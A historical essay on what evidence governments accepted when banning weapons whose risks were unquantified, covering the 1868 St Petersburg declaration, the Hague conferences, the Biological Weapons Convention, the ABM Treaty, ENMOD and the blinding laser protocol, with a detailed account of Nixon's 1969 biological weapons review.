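# What evidence arms control negotiators accepted for risks nobody had quantified

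## What does it mean to ban something without a number for the risk?

Some arms control agreements cover weapons with a long record of harm, such as landmines. Others address harm that had not yet happened, or had happened only on a small scale, when governments signed. Between 1972 and 1995 states gave up biological weapons, nationwide defences against ballistic missiles, the manipulation of the environment as a means of war, and lasers built to blind soldiers. None of the four treaties contains an estimate of how likely the feared harm was. Governments accepted limits on their own armed forces anyway, and it is not obvious what grounds they considered sufficient. The question has come up again over artificial intelligence, where advocates of restrictions describe grave harms but disagree widely about their likelihood.

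### Probability and consequence

"Risk" has several technical meanings. The standard one in many disciplines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), is the expected value of an unwanted event, meaning its probability multiplied by a measure of its severity:

R = p × C

Here p is the chance that the event happens within some period and C is the harm if it does. An estimate of C is a *quantified consequence*, and an estimate of p is a *quantified probability*. We can have one without the other. In 1970 the World Health Organization estimated that releasing 50 kilograms of anthrax spores upwind of a city of 500,000 people would infect 125,000 and kill 95,000, figures that medical histories such as *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* still repeat. If the chance of such an attack in a given decade is one in ten, the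 expected toll is 9,500 deaths, and if it is one in ten thousand, the expected toll is about ten. The WHO calculation doesn't help anyone choose between these probabilities, because it covers only spores, wind and lungs, while p depends on what governments intend and what deters them.

Estimates of consequence also vary in quality. In 1969, experts reporting to the United Nations Secretary-General explained how to make one for nerve gas. The method is to multiply the concentration of the agent in the air by the minutes of exposure to get a dosage, then draw lines of equal dosage downwind of the release. If a dosage of 30 milligram-minutes per cubic metre kills half of those exposed, more than half of the people inside the line marked 30 will die. The arithmetic is simple, but the experts called their account of the effects of chemical weapons "somewhat conjectural" because nobody had studied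 the more lethal modern agents in actual war. They offered their worked examples "merely to illustrate what might happen".

Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly known. All four treaties were decisions under uncertainty, so the case for each needed a different kind of argument. A *plausibility argument* names a mechanism that leads to grave harm and gives reasons to take it seriously, without estimating its probability. The preamble of the environmental warfare treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1976), is an example. The parties recognised that scientific advances "may open new possibilities" for modifying the environment, and that hostile use "could have effects extremely harmful to human welfare". The American and Soviet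 negotiators of the missile defence treaty went a little further, declaring in its preamble that limits on defences would reduce the "risk of outbreak of war involving nuclear weapons", without saying by how much.

The *standard of evidence* is how strong such a showing must be to be sufficient for a decision. It need not be the standard scientists use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Grounding a sound aircraft is a false positive, and flying a defective one is a false negative. Scientists deciding what belongs in a textbook guard mainly against false positives, but an airline with a doubtful engine ought to guard against the false negative, and so should act on evidence too weak for a scientific paper. The precautionary principle generalises this kind of reasoning.

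The *burden of proof* is a separate matter that determines which side loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. In the engine example, doubt keeps the aircraft on the ground, but in most treaty negotiations it leaves the weapon legal, because a ban requires agreement.

An *advance ban* is a restriction agreed before a weapon has been used, or widely used, in war. Scholars also call this "ex ante regulation". The usual example is the blinding laser treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, described it in *Ban on Blinding Laser Weapons to Become Binding International Law* (1998) as an instance of law "preventing a horrific new form of suffering". The term fits biological weapons less well, because Japan's Unit 731 had already killed thousands of Chinese people in anthrax experiments before and during the Second World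 War. The missile defence treaty forestalled a nationwide system, though smaller ones already existed or were under construction.

### The four treaties

States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Its parties may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological weapons. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) puts the number of parties at 189.

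The United States and the Soviet Union signed the bilateral Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972 (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1972). Each side agreed not to defend its whole territory against ballistic missiles, but could have two defensive sites with at most 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

The environmental warfare convention (ENMOD) opened for signature in Geneva on 18 May 1977 and has 78 parties, according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. It prohibits them from damaging one another by deliberately manipulating natural processes where the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe".

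The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* of 13 October 1995, Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), bans using laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye, or transferring them to anyone. It had 111 parties in March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

These treaties restrict states to different degrees. The BWC bans possession, while ENMOD bans only hostile use, and its Article III protects peaceful work on the same techniques. Protocol IV leaves states free to develop and stockpile blinding lasers, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out. It also has no provision for *verification*, the means by which parties check that others comply. Under the ABM Treaty, each side could verify the other's compliance with its own technical means, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere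 with the other's. It is the only one of the four treaties that has ended. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002.

### Where the states negotiated

The evidence for both the BWC and ENMOD had to satisfy the United States and the Soviet Union first. Both treaties came out of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (CCD) in Geneva, where talks on the BWC began in 1969. On 5 August 1971 the two governments tabled separate but identical drafts of the BWC, and the CCD finished its work on the treaty less than eight weeks later. They also tabled identical drafts of ENMOD in August 1975, after three rounds of private talks. Other delegations could still change the text, within limits. Some tried to remove the ENMOD threshold of "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, but failed because there was no consensus for removing it. Once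 the CCD had agreed a text, it went to the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority was enough. ENMOD passed there by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions.

The ABM Treaty needed no such forum, since two governments negotiated it directly.

The CCW is different again because the 1980 convention itself holds only technical provisions, such as those on entry into force and amendment, while the rules on particular weapons are in protocols annexed to it. States can therefore add a protocol when a new weapon appears. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by the ICRC lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck, is the fullest account of how Protocol IV came about and explains why adding it was difficult. The review conference was likely to require consensus, so the few states opposed to the protocol could block it. A consensus rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the ban,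 however good their evidence. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, most governments thought that such weapons were science fiction, and five years later they were still indifferent to "a potential problem the urgency of which had not been proved".

Advocates of a laser ban had one legal argument that did not require an estimate of probability. The law of war prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *General Principles on the Use of Weapons (Rules 70–71)*, trace this rule, which protects combatants, through treaties from the nineteenth-century St Petersburg Declaration onwards, and treat it as binding on all states by custom. According to *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, many states understand it as a balance between military necessity and the injury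 a weapon is expected to inflict. The rule is convenient for an advance ban because a government can apply it by considering what the weapon does to a soldier it hits, without predicting whether any army will field it.

States agree that there is a rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but they disagree about how to tell when a weapon breaks it. At an ICRC meeting in April 1991, experts were divided on whether blinding a soldier with a laser was already illegal, although the vast majority favoured a specific treaty. Doswald-Beck also met officials who could not accept any limits on the harm done to soldiers during hostilities. The case against blinding lasers was harder to make because lasers are precise and the ones in question would not kill. The rule was the original motive for the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons, but it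 has little bearing on missile interceptors or altered rainfall patterns.

### Inferring a standard that nobody wrote down

No treaty states how much evidence was enough, so a historian has to infer it by comparing the evidence officials had with what they agreed to do. Several kinds of documents survive, and they are useful for different questions.

Public speeches show what a government expected its audience to find persuasive. At the London ceremony when the BWC entered into force in 1975, the British minister David Ennals called biological warfare "potentially a most frightening method of armed conflict". The speech came years after the British decision and is poor evidence of what produced it.

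In 1969 President Nixon's White House ordered a review of American policy on chemical and biological weapons. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's response, *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), dated 15 October, set out the policy options with the arguments for and against each. A version of 10 November, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), lists what had put the subject on the agenda: accidents in testing, transport and storage, the use of herbicides and riot control agents in Vietnam, new proposals in Geneva and New York, and pressure from Congress. None of these is an estimate of the threat. The paper describes American information on the Soviet chemical programme as "rather extensive yet incomplete in some important details", including the size of the stockpile.

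Papers like these are limited because they come from agencies that the outcome would affect, and because they set out reasons without showing how much weight the president gave to each. Historians can also read the memoranda, many of them once secret, in the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, but that collection documents only one government's deliberations.

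Changes between drafts show what states refused to give up. Sweden's proposal on lasers covered any use against people with the "intention or expected result of seriously damaging the eyesight of persons". On 1 September 1995 the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision". Six weeks later, Article 1 of Protocol IV used almost the same phrase, and this narrower wording did not ban range-finders and target designators. ENMOD's negotiators quantified the size of the harm but not its likelihood. The ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or any Hostile Use* (2026) explains that the Understandings they attached to the text define "widespread" as an area of several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as a period of months, or about a season.

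The reasons a government gives in public may not be the ones that shaped its decision. In its 1995 announcement, the Pentagon emphasised how much American forces depended on lasers and how lasers could spare civilians. Doswald-Beck instead attributes the change of policy to a Human Rights Watch report on American laser programmes, the press comment that followed, further contacts by the ICRC, and letters from Congress, one of them with 51 signatures. She is not a neutral witness either, having worked for the organisation that led the campaign. The record is thinnest for the most important part of the negotiations, when a few states settled the wording of the most disputed article in a private consultation on 3 October 1995. They then presented it to the other delegations as the only possible version. By the next session, two days later, delegations had little left to do except make general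 statements of support.

An agreement shows only that the evidence was enough in the circumstances, including any pressure to agree and how little the parties had to give up. The same evidence might not have been enough to ban a weapon that generals valued highly.

### Five questions

To compare the negotiations, it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. *Was the mechanism demonstrated?* Had anyone shown, in trials or in war, that the weapon could do what people feared? Doctors knew how a laser beam destroys a retina. Setting off an earthquake on purpose, which is among the examples in the ENMOD Understandings, was another matter.

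2. *Was the consequence estimated?* If so, the scenario behind the figure matters as much as the figure. The 95,000 anthrax deaths assume a particular quantity of spores, a city of a particular size and a cooperative wind.

3. *Was the probability estimated?* A statement that some measure will raise or lower a risk, like the one in the ABM preamble, does not count as an estimate.

4. *What did restraint cost?* The *cost of restraint* is everything a state gives up by accepting a restriction. It includes economic benefit and *military utility*, which is how useful armed forces expect a weapon to be. Exemptions reduce it, so the list of what stayed legal belongs in the answer. The cost also fixes the break-even probability, the likelihood of harm above which a restriction is worth having.

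5. *Who carried the burden of proof?* The procedure gives a formal answer, and under consensus it is always the side that wants the ban. In practice the burden can move. When government experts met in January 1995 to prepare the CCW review conference, 25 countries supported a laser protocol and only the United States opposed having one at all. The rules still allowed a single state to block it, but by then it was the Americans who had to explain themselves.

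## How did the first weapons negotiators treat weapons nobody had used?

Governments faced such questions long before the Cold War. In 1868 they banned a bullet that armies had barely begun to use. In 1899 they debated gas shells, which did not yet exist, and bombs dropped from balloons, which nobody could yet steer.

### Explosive bullets, 1868

In 1863 Russian military authorities invented a bullet that exploded when it struck something hard, to use against ammunition wagons. Four years later they modified it to explode on contact with soft material too, which meant it would explode inside a person. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a page in a Swedish legal database, the Russian government considered the new bullet inhuman. It did not want to use the bullet itself or let another country take advantage of it, so it proposed that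 all countries renounce it.

In the House of Lords that July, the Earl of Malmesbury praised the Russian emperor's chivalry and, according to Hansard, called the inventions "very formidable projectiles". Russia may also have had other motives. It had suffered about 256,000 casualties in the Crimean War, and it could expect its rivals to copy the bullet it had just invented.

Armies had not yet used the exploding bullet widely, so nobody could count its victims, but its mechanism was clear enough that officers could foresee the wound from the design. The charge burst in the body, and the gases and casing fragments tore the surrounding flesh. Delegates from Prussia, France, Britain, Persia and more than a dozen other states first met on 9 November 1868, according to the official minutes, published in Russian as *Протоколы заседаний Военной конференции по вопросу об употреблении разрывных пуль*.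 They signed a treaty about a month later.

The preamble to the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* contains the earliest treaty version of the rule against unnecessary suffering. The signatories agreed that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough for this. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" therefore go beyond that object. An ordinary bullet already disables the man it hits, so an explosion inside him mostly adds suffering.

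The signatories also gave up little. They banned only projectiles under 400 grammes, which exempted artillery shells. The ban applied only in wars among themselves and lapsed if an outsider joined the fighting. Britain had wanted freedom of action in colonial wars. For future inventions, the parties promised to seek an understanding whenever someone drew up "a precise proposition", so the principle did not by itself prohibit anything new.

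### Mahan's objection to gas shells

Twenty-six governments sent delegations to The Hague in May 1899 at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II. Hawkins (1986) explains in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* that Russia wanted only to stop armaments from growing, although many people expected a disarmament conference. Russia asked the other governments to forgo new firearms and explosives. The delegates immediately disagreed about what "new" meant, and a French admiral objected that a new type of cannon was just an old one gradually improved. Nine states voted to ban automatic muskets, which existed but which no army had adopted, while six opposed the ban and six abstained. Frederick Holls, an American delegate, noted in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* that Russia was the only great power willing to accept such limits where the efficiency of weapons was at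 stake.

After making little progress, the Russian naval delegate, Captain Scheine, proposed a narrower ban on shells that spread asphyxiating gas. His supporters had no trials or casualties to cite. They compared these shells to poisoned drinking water, and said that gas fired into a besieged city would kill more civilians than ordinary shells and that asphyxiation was a crueller way to die than being shot.

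Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, cast the only vote in the subcommission against the proposal to ban gas shells. William Hull's 1908 history, *The Two Hague Conferences*, reproduces the reasons Mahan entered in the record. His main reason was that no such shell was in practical use or had been adequately tested, so the delegates could not know whether it would be militarily decisive or would injure men more than was necessary to disable them. Mahan added that people had once condemned firearms and torpedoes as cruel and treacherous, and that armed forces now used both without scruple. He also thought it illogical to be "tender about asphyxiating men with gas" while allowing a torpedo to sink an ironclad at midnight and drown four or five hundred sailors. He argued that men would "be able to vote intelligently on the subject" only after someone had successfully produced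 a gas shell.

Mahan was applying the St Petersburg test, under which a weapon is unlawful if it does more harm than is needed to disable a man. Applying the test requires knowing how much harm the weapon does. In 1868 the Russians had a bullet to examine, but in 1899 there was no shell to examine. Mahan put the burden of proof on advocates of an advance ban and required evidence of demonstrated effects, which none of them could provide.

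The best reply in the record concerned civilians. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, wrote in his diary that torpedoes strike only naval forces, whereas gas might kill vast numbers of non-combatants in towns, including women and children. Nobody needed a trial to see that gas released in a city would reach the people living there, although a trial might have shown how many it would kill. White thought this argument had force and was unhappy with his own delegation's vote, but he asked what a layman could do against the foremost military and naval experts. The subcommission's president, Jonkheer van Karnebeek of the Netherlands, appealed to the Americans to make the vote unanimous, since six states had voted yes only on that condition. Mahan refused, calling it a question of principle.

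Better evidence might not have changed the American vote. In his instructions to the delegation, the secretary of state doubted that making wars less destructive would make them rarer, and questioned the wisdom of "restraining the inventive genius of our people". Every government except the United States and Britain signed the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, in which the parties agreed not to use, in wars among themselves, projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread such gases. Britain, which had made its support conditional on unanimity, accepted the declaration in 1907, leaving the United States alone in opposition.

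The First World War supplied the evidence that Mahan had asked for, but people still disagreed about what it meant. The Trench, a site about chemical and biological weapons, cites an official British count of 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom at most 6,062, or 3.3 per cent, died. Defenders of gas used figures like these to argue that it was humane. A 1935 American article claimed that 24 per cent of US soldiers hit by bullets or shrapnel had died, against two per cent of gas casualties. By that measure, Mahan had been right to doubt that gas would be less merciful than existing weapons. But a death rate doesn't measure how men suffered or what gas might do to a city. The Geneva Protocol followed in 1925.

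The Hague delegates had more evidence about the dum-dum, an expanding bullet that Britain had made in India, but they still could not agree on the facts. Its bad reputation came partly from tests by a Professor Bruns at Tübingen, who had found frightful wounds. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, replied that Bruns had fired a different bullet, with far more exposed lead, and that fully jacketed bullets did not stop a determined attacker. He described a man in India who was hit five times and then walked to an English hospital. The committee approved a ban on expanding bullets by twenty votes to two, with one abstention. Holls, whose delegation had sided with Britain, complained that nobody had tried to answer the British arguments on their merits.

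### A ban with an expiry date

At the same conference, a subcommission voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons. A week later another American, Captain William Crozier, who had voted for that ban, proposed a different way of dealing with ignorance by asking for a ban lasting five years.

Crozier separated what the delegates knew from what they did not. Existing balloons could not be steered and carried little. Explosives dropped from them would land wherever the balloons happened to drift, hitting soldiers and civilians alike, so he thought a ban made sense. But a steerable airship might one day strike the decisive point of a battle at the decisive moment, which could shorten the fighting and spare everyone elsewhere. He argued that a permanent ban would mean deciding without knowing what such a weapon could do. The delegates could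 extend a temporary ban if the weapon's bad qualities still predominated later, and meanwhile they should stay "within the limits of our knowledge". Russia sought a ten-year ban but failed, and the conference unanimously adopted a five-year one.

Mahan and Crozier both argued from ignorance, but Crozier could point to a defect that everyone already knew about, while Mahan was discussing a shell that nobody had made. Crozier's compromise banned bombing from balloons for five years, whatever individual states thought of the evidence. After that, the burden of proof would shift to the ban's supporters, because the ban would end unless they secured a new one.

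This arrangement depended on governments meeting again in time. The ban expired in July 1904, and the next Hague conference did not open until 1907. By then France had a steerable airship, *La Patrie*, which had carried the French prime minister and war minister around Paris for two hours. Reports also reached The Hague of a German airship that flew at thirty miles an hour. Belgium proposed renewing the ban for five years, and Britain persuaded the conference to extend it until the end of a third peace conference. The vote was 29 to 8, with seven abstentions. Germany, France and Russia voted against, although Russia had proposed the original ban. Japan abstained because the great military powers were divided, and it saw little use in accepting a ban with some of them while it had to keep up with the rest.

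War broke out in 1914 before the third conference could meet, so the 1907 ban never expired. This mattered little, because several of the main belligerents had never agreed to it. An Italian airman had already dropped bombs from an aeroplane over Libya in 1911, and by 1918 all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. Crozier had expected governments to reconsider the ban once they had better information, and they did, mainly because airships had become useful.

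### Arguing without victims

Campaigns against weapons usually draw on public outrage at what a weapon has done to people. Before a weapon has been used, campaigners have no casualties or destruction to show. Governments that want the weapon can call the danger speculative, as Mahan did, and governments with no stake in it have little reason to act. Campaigners can lose credibility if they exaggerate the danger to compensate.

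In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, too little is known about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are clear, control has become difficult and expensive. The philosopher Neil Renic, writing on weapons for the ICRC (2019), discusses this dilemma but notes that delay can sometimes help a campaign. Blinding lasers, for example, seemed less like science fiction once manufacturers were close to selling them.

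When a weapon has no victims yet, campaigners compare it to weapons that people already condemn. Examples include the 1899 comparison of gas to poisoned water and the ICRC's later comparison of blinding lasers to the gas of 1918. Negotiators also drew analogies in legal texts. The preambles to all three Hague declarations on weapons refer back to St Petersburg, although an explosive bullet has little physical resemblance to a balloon. In *Humanitarian Calculus*, a 2025 talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), the MIT historian Elena Kempf described a second argument. Besides unnecessary suffering, which people judged partly by what military surgeons could repair, advocates of bans warned of damage to shipping lines or the obliteration of major cities. The abstract of her dissertation, of the same title, places these larger fears in the 1920s debates over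 submarines and chemical warfare.

Opponents of a ban can use analogies too. Two of Mahan's three reasons compared gas with weapons that everyone accepted, and his comparison with drowning sailors was at least as vivid as the other side's comparison with poisoned wells. An analogy can show that a new weapon shares some feature with a forbidden one, but not that this is the feature that matters or that the new weapon will work as people fear.

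### Did the early rules on bombing matter?

Some scholars of the law of war argue that even a failed early rule is useful, because it makes a weapon subject to law and later negotiators can build on it. Their best example is expanding bullets, but it shows only that a successful rule can spread to a similar weapon, since the 1868 St Petersburg declaration had not failed. Britain could say that the dum-dum did not explode and so did not breach the declaration, but it had trouble showing that the bullet respected the declaration's spirit. Ardagh told the Hague delegates that Britain accepted the St Petersburg principles in letter and spirit, and in 1907 Britain accepted the ban on expanding bullets as well.

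Air bombing is a harder test of the early rules, but there are signs that they had some influence. When French aircraft first bombed German factories on a large scale in 1915, France felt the need to justify the raid by saying that the factories were making asphyxiating gas. In 1923 a commission of jurists wrote rules of air warfare that forbade bombing to terrorise civilians. No government adopted them as a treaty, but the League of Nations invoked them when it condemned the bombing of towns in Spain and China in the 1930s. A Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963 when it judged the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. States did not agree on detailed treaty rules for air attacks on targets on land until 1977.

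The balloon declaration didn't prevent the destruction of cities in the Second World War, and it's hard to show that it led to the rules of 1977. The 1907 conference also amended the ordinary rules of land warfare to forbid attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", so as to cover aircraft. France argued that these rules made a special rule for the air unnecessary. Even if nobody had proposed a ban on balloons, later lawyers could have reached much the same position from the land rules.

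The history of bombing also suggests that a lack of victims was not the main obstacle to agreement. Governments had plenty of evidence of what bombs did to towns after 1918, and newspaper readers had it too after the destruction of Guernica in 1937. At the League's disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed abolishing bombers. The other delegations did not agree, partly because a country with a civil air fleet might still bomb its neighbours.

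## What persuaded states to ban biological weapons?

In 1969 President Nixon gave up an American biological arsenal that had taken 25 years to build, although no treaty required it. His officials had debated the question for six months in secret papers that the government has since released, so their reasons are easier to follow than those of any other state. The decision also settled much of what negotiators in Geneva could later agree on.

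According to Tucker (2000), in *Biological warfare*, the army by then had two lethal bacteria (anthrax and tularaemia), three incapacitating microbes and two toxins. It had loaded them into bomblets, spray tanks and other munitions and kept them in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. But the stocks were small. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that they came to pounds, not tons, and the inventory included only eight aircraft sprayers.

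### The review of 1969

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, started the review on 30 April 1969 by recommending that the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and military policy, study chemical and biological weapons at once. He expected criticism of both programmes to grow. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) includes the order that followed on 28 May, National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). In it, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked the departments what threat other countries posed, how useful the weapons were, and whether the United States should ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

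The harshest assessment came from the President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that studied biological weapons that summer. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) recounts its objections. The agents were unreliable, and they were slow because every infection has an incubation period. Once released, they might also mutate or persist in animals. A disease that settles in rats or livestock may still be there when the attacker's own troops occupy the ground. The committee recommended renouncing offensive biological warfare and destroying the stocks. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, endorsed this in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October.

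A private meeting in Massachusetts on 25 July had come to much the same view. Two Harvard scientists, Paul Doty and Matthew Meselson, co-chaired it, and the 29 participants included a member of Kissinger's staff. Joseph Slater, the president of the Salk Institute, reported to Kissinger that the group thought uncertainties in "developing, delivering, detecting and protecting against such agents" probably minimised the need for them (Slater, 1969). The group also thought the agents added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. It was not opposed to all such weapons, since it thought a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable.

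The military disagreed and, according to Tucker and Mahan, called the same weapons reliable and controllable in a paper written for the review. There was evidence for this from 1964, when the United States ran twenty night-time trials in the Pacific in which a jet sprayed bacteria upwind of tugboats carrying caged monkeys. In the largest trial the cloud was 32 miles long and travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

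Laird withdrew the paper. In August he had told an assistant secretary that he wanted the department's contribution to the study to include the views of all interested parts of the department, and that he expected to be consulted while the papers on key issues were being drafted. The contribution ran so late that Kissinger extended the deadline for the whole study to 5 October. When it came, the defense secretary's office recommended keeping only defensive research. Laird's intervention makes the review harder to use as a record of how officials weighed evidence, because it removed the strongest technical case for the weapons before the options reached the president.

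### Three arguments on each side

On 10 November the officials in charge of the review finished their options paper, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*. They asked first whether the United States should keep a lethal biological capability, and gave three arguments for it:

1. It could help to deter others from using biological weapons.
2. Without factories and delivery systems, the country could not rebuild the capability within any likely warning time.
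3. Keeping it cost very little, and it was a hedge against technological surprise and a possible strategic option.

They also gave three arguments against:

1. Control of the area that known agents would affect was "uncertain".
2. The United States did not seem to need the capability to deter a strategic biological attack.
3. Keeping it limited American flexibility in arms control.

None of the six arguments includes a number of casualties or the chance that anyone would start a biological war. Only one of the three objections, the point about control, concerned the weapons themselves, and the officials disagreed about it. According to a footnote, the agents needed large safety zones, but tests to date had shown that forces could control the agents in anything short of a strategic attack.

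Intelligence did not help much. The officials described their information on Soviet biological weapons as much less firm than their information on Soviet chemical weapons. They agreed that the Soviet Union had all the means to develop an offensive capability, but thought it "unlikely" that Moscow would use biological weapons as its main weapon in a first strategic strike. This was about as close as they came to estimating a probability. They also wrote, wrongly, that nobody was known to have used biological weapons in modern times. Japanese aircraft had dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns in 1940 and caused outbreaks, and American intelligence had later given the head of the Japanese programme immunity from prosecution in exchange for his data.

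The biological programme cost $36.4 million a year, of which $29.4 million went to research and testing, $5.5 million to the pilot production plant, and $1.5 million to replenishing the stocks. Chemical warfare cost $172 million. All the departments wanted defensive research to continue, so renunciation would save the $7 million for the plant and the stocks, plus whatever part of the research served only offensive ends. The Joint Chiefs used the low cost as a reason to keep the weapons. At a meeting on 30 October, Kissinger called the programme's low priority a form of tacit arms control.

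*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of that meeting. Kissinger asked for an example of how the United States might be the first to use an incapacitating agent. Admiral Vannoy, for the Joint Chiefs, suggested using it on an island, where it would cause a high fever that began within two to four days and lasted a week or ten days. Kissinger asked whether it might kill people who were already weak. Vannoy conceded that it would cause some deaths, possibly among children and the elderly. Dr McRae, one of the science officials, then said they had little data for judging how effective the weapons would be even on an island. The Pacific trials had shown that a cloud could infect monkeys many miles away, but not whether giving some of the defenders a fever would help an invasion.

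Kissinger also came to the meeting with doubts. In *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, his staff had called the effectiveness and controllability of the weapons "admittedly questionable", and the ideas of deterring or retaliating with them "doubtful at best". They also pointed out that with a research base and the existing plant in readiness, the United States could move quickly to produce agents for offensive use, so it might be able to regain the capability it gave up.

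By 17 November every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported limiting the programme to defensive research, with enough offensive work to protect against surprise. Nixon opened the NSC meeting the next day by calling the subject one "about which we have little real knowledge". Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, had prepared a briefing in which he began by admitting that American knowledge of the Soviet programme was limited. Wheeler then made another plausibility argument, this time for keeping the stocks. He said that they were cheap, that nobody could verify what the enemy had, and that it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond to an attack.

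Wheeler's argument failed because a stockpile of germs would be useful after a Soviet germ attack only if the president wanted to answer in kind, and Wheeler himself told the meeting that the United States would have to make a massive conventional or nuclear response. Advocates of renunciation could therefore accept that a Soviet attack was possible and would have terrible consequences, and still say that American anthrax would not help.

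### Why unpredictability counted twice

Nixon announced his decision on 25 November in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). He said that biological warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might produce global epidemics and affect the health of future generations. The United States would therefore renounce all biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, confine itself to defensive research, and support the principles of a British draft treaty. A week earlier Nixon had told his advisers that they had few facts, but he assured his audience that the review had based policy on facts rather than on fears about what the facts might be.

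Unpredictability was a reason to give the weapons up. It increased the feared harm to civilians and to countries outside a war, since nobody could say how far a disease would travel or when it would stop. It also made the weapons less useful to generals, who couldn't plan an attack around an effect that depended on the wind and on who happened to be immune. Both lowered the break-even probability, meaning how likely a biological war had to be for renunciation to be worthwhile, so officials could favour renunciation without knowing how likely such a war was.

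Nixon's warning resembles the appeals to large-scale destruction that Elena Kempf described in her CISAC talk. Nobody could calculate the consequences of a deliberately started global epidemic, and Nixon gave this ignorance as a reason to renounce biological weapons. Captain Mahan had given ignorance as a reason not to ban gas shells, but he was keeping an option open, while Nixon already had biological weapons and most of his advisers had told him they were not worth keeping.

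Tucker considers the official reasons "demonstrably false". He writes that field trials had shown the agents to be fairly predictable under a wide range of conditions, and that those in the American arsenal could not have started a global epidemic because none passed from person to person. He suggests that officials may instead have feared that poorer countries would acquire germs as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons, and wanted to mislead them into thinking germs had little military value. Nixon may also have hoped to deflect criticism of the herbicides and tear gas that American forces were using in Vietnam.

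Tucker is right about the epidemics as far as the existing arsenal goes. The options paper had said only that some agents could cause disease that spread beyond the people first infected, and Nixon went much further. But the doubts about military value were not meant only for foreign governments, because Kissinger's staff had expressed them in a top secret document.

The trials in the Pacific also answered only part of the question. They showed how a cloud behaves, which depends on measurable weather, but could not show whether an organism would later mutate or settle in wild animals. Testing that would have meant releasing it where animals live and waiting, which might have caused the harm the experiment was meant to assess. The agents were not contagious between people, but that did not address the advisers' worry about animals. Tularaemia circulates among rabbits and rodents, and mosquitoes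 carry Venezuelan equine encephalitis, another agent in the arsenal, between horses and people.

The case for renunciation still contains a tension. If the weapons were as unreliable as the scientists believed, an attack might well fail, and the expected harm was smaller. If they worked as well as the trials suggested, they were more dangerous but also harder to give up. Officials never had to decide which was right, because a president who believed either the scientists or the trials could find a reason to renounce the weapons.

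### Casualty estimates without a probability

The public had much more vivid evidence than the options paper contained. In July 1969, while the American review was under way, the United Nations published the Secretary-General's report on chemical and biological weapons, written by a group of experts that included an American. The report compared what a single bomber might do to an unprotected population. A one-megaton nuclear bomb would affect up to 300 square kilometres and fifteen tons of nerve agent up to 60, while ten tons of a biological agent might affect up to 100,000. The biological agent would take days to cause illness and would not damage buildings.

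The World Health Organization's 1970 scenario, which estimated 95,000 deaths from anthrax, assumed that an aircraft would release the spores along a two-kilometre line and that they would drift more than 20 kilometres. For the same quantity of other organisms, the scenario estimated 30,000 deaths from tularaemia and about 150 from Q fever, although Q fever would make roughly as many people ill as anthrax. The choice of organism alone changed the estimated number of deaths by a factor of more than 600, without accounting for a change of wind, so the death toll from a biological attack could fall almost anywhere in this range.

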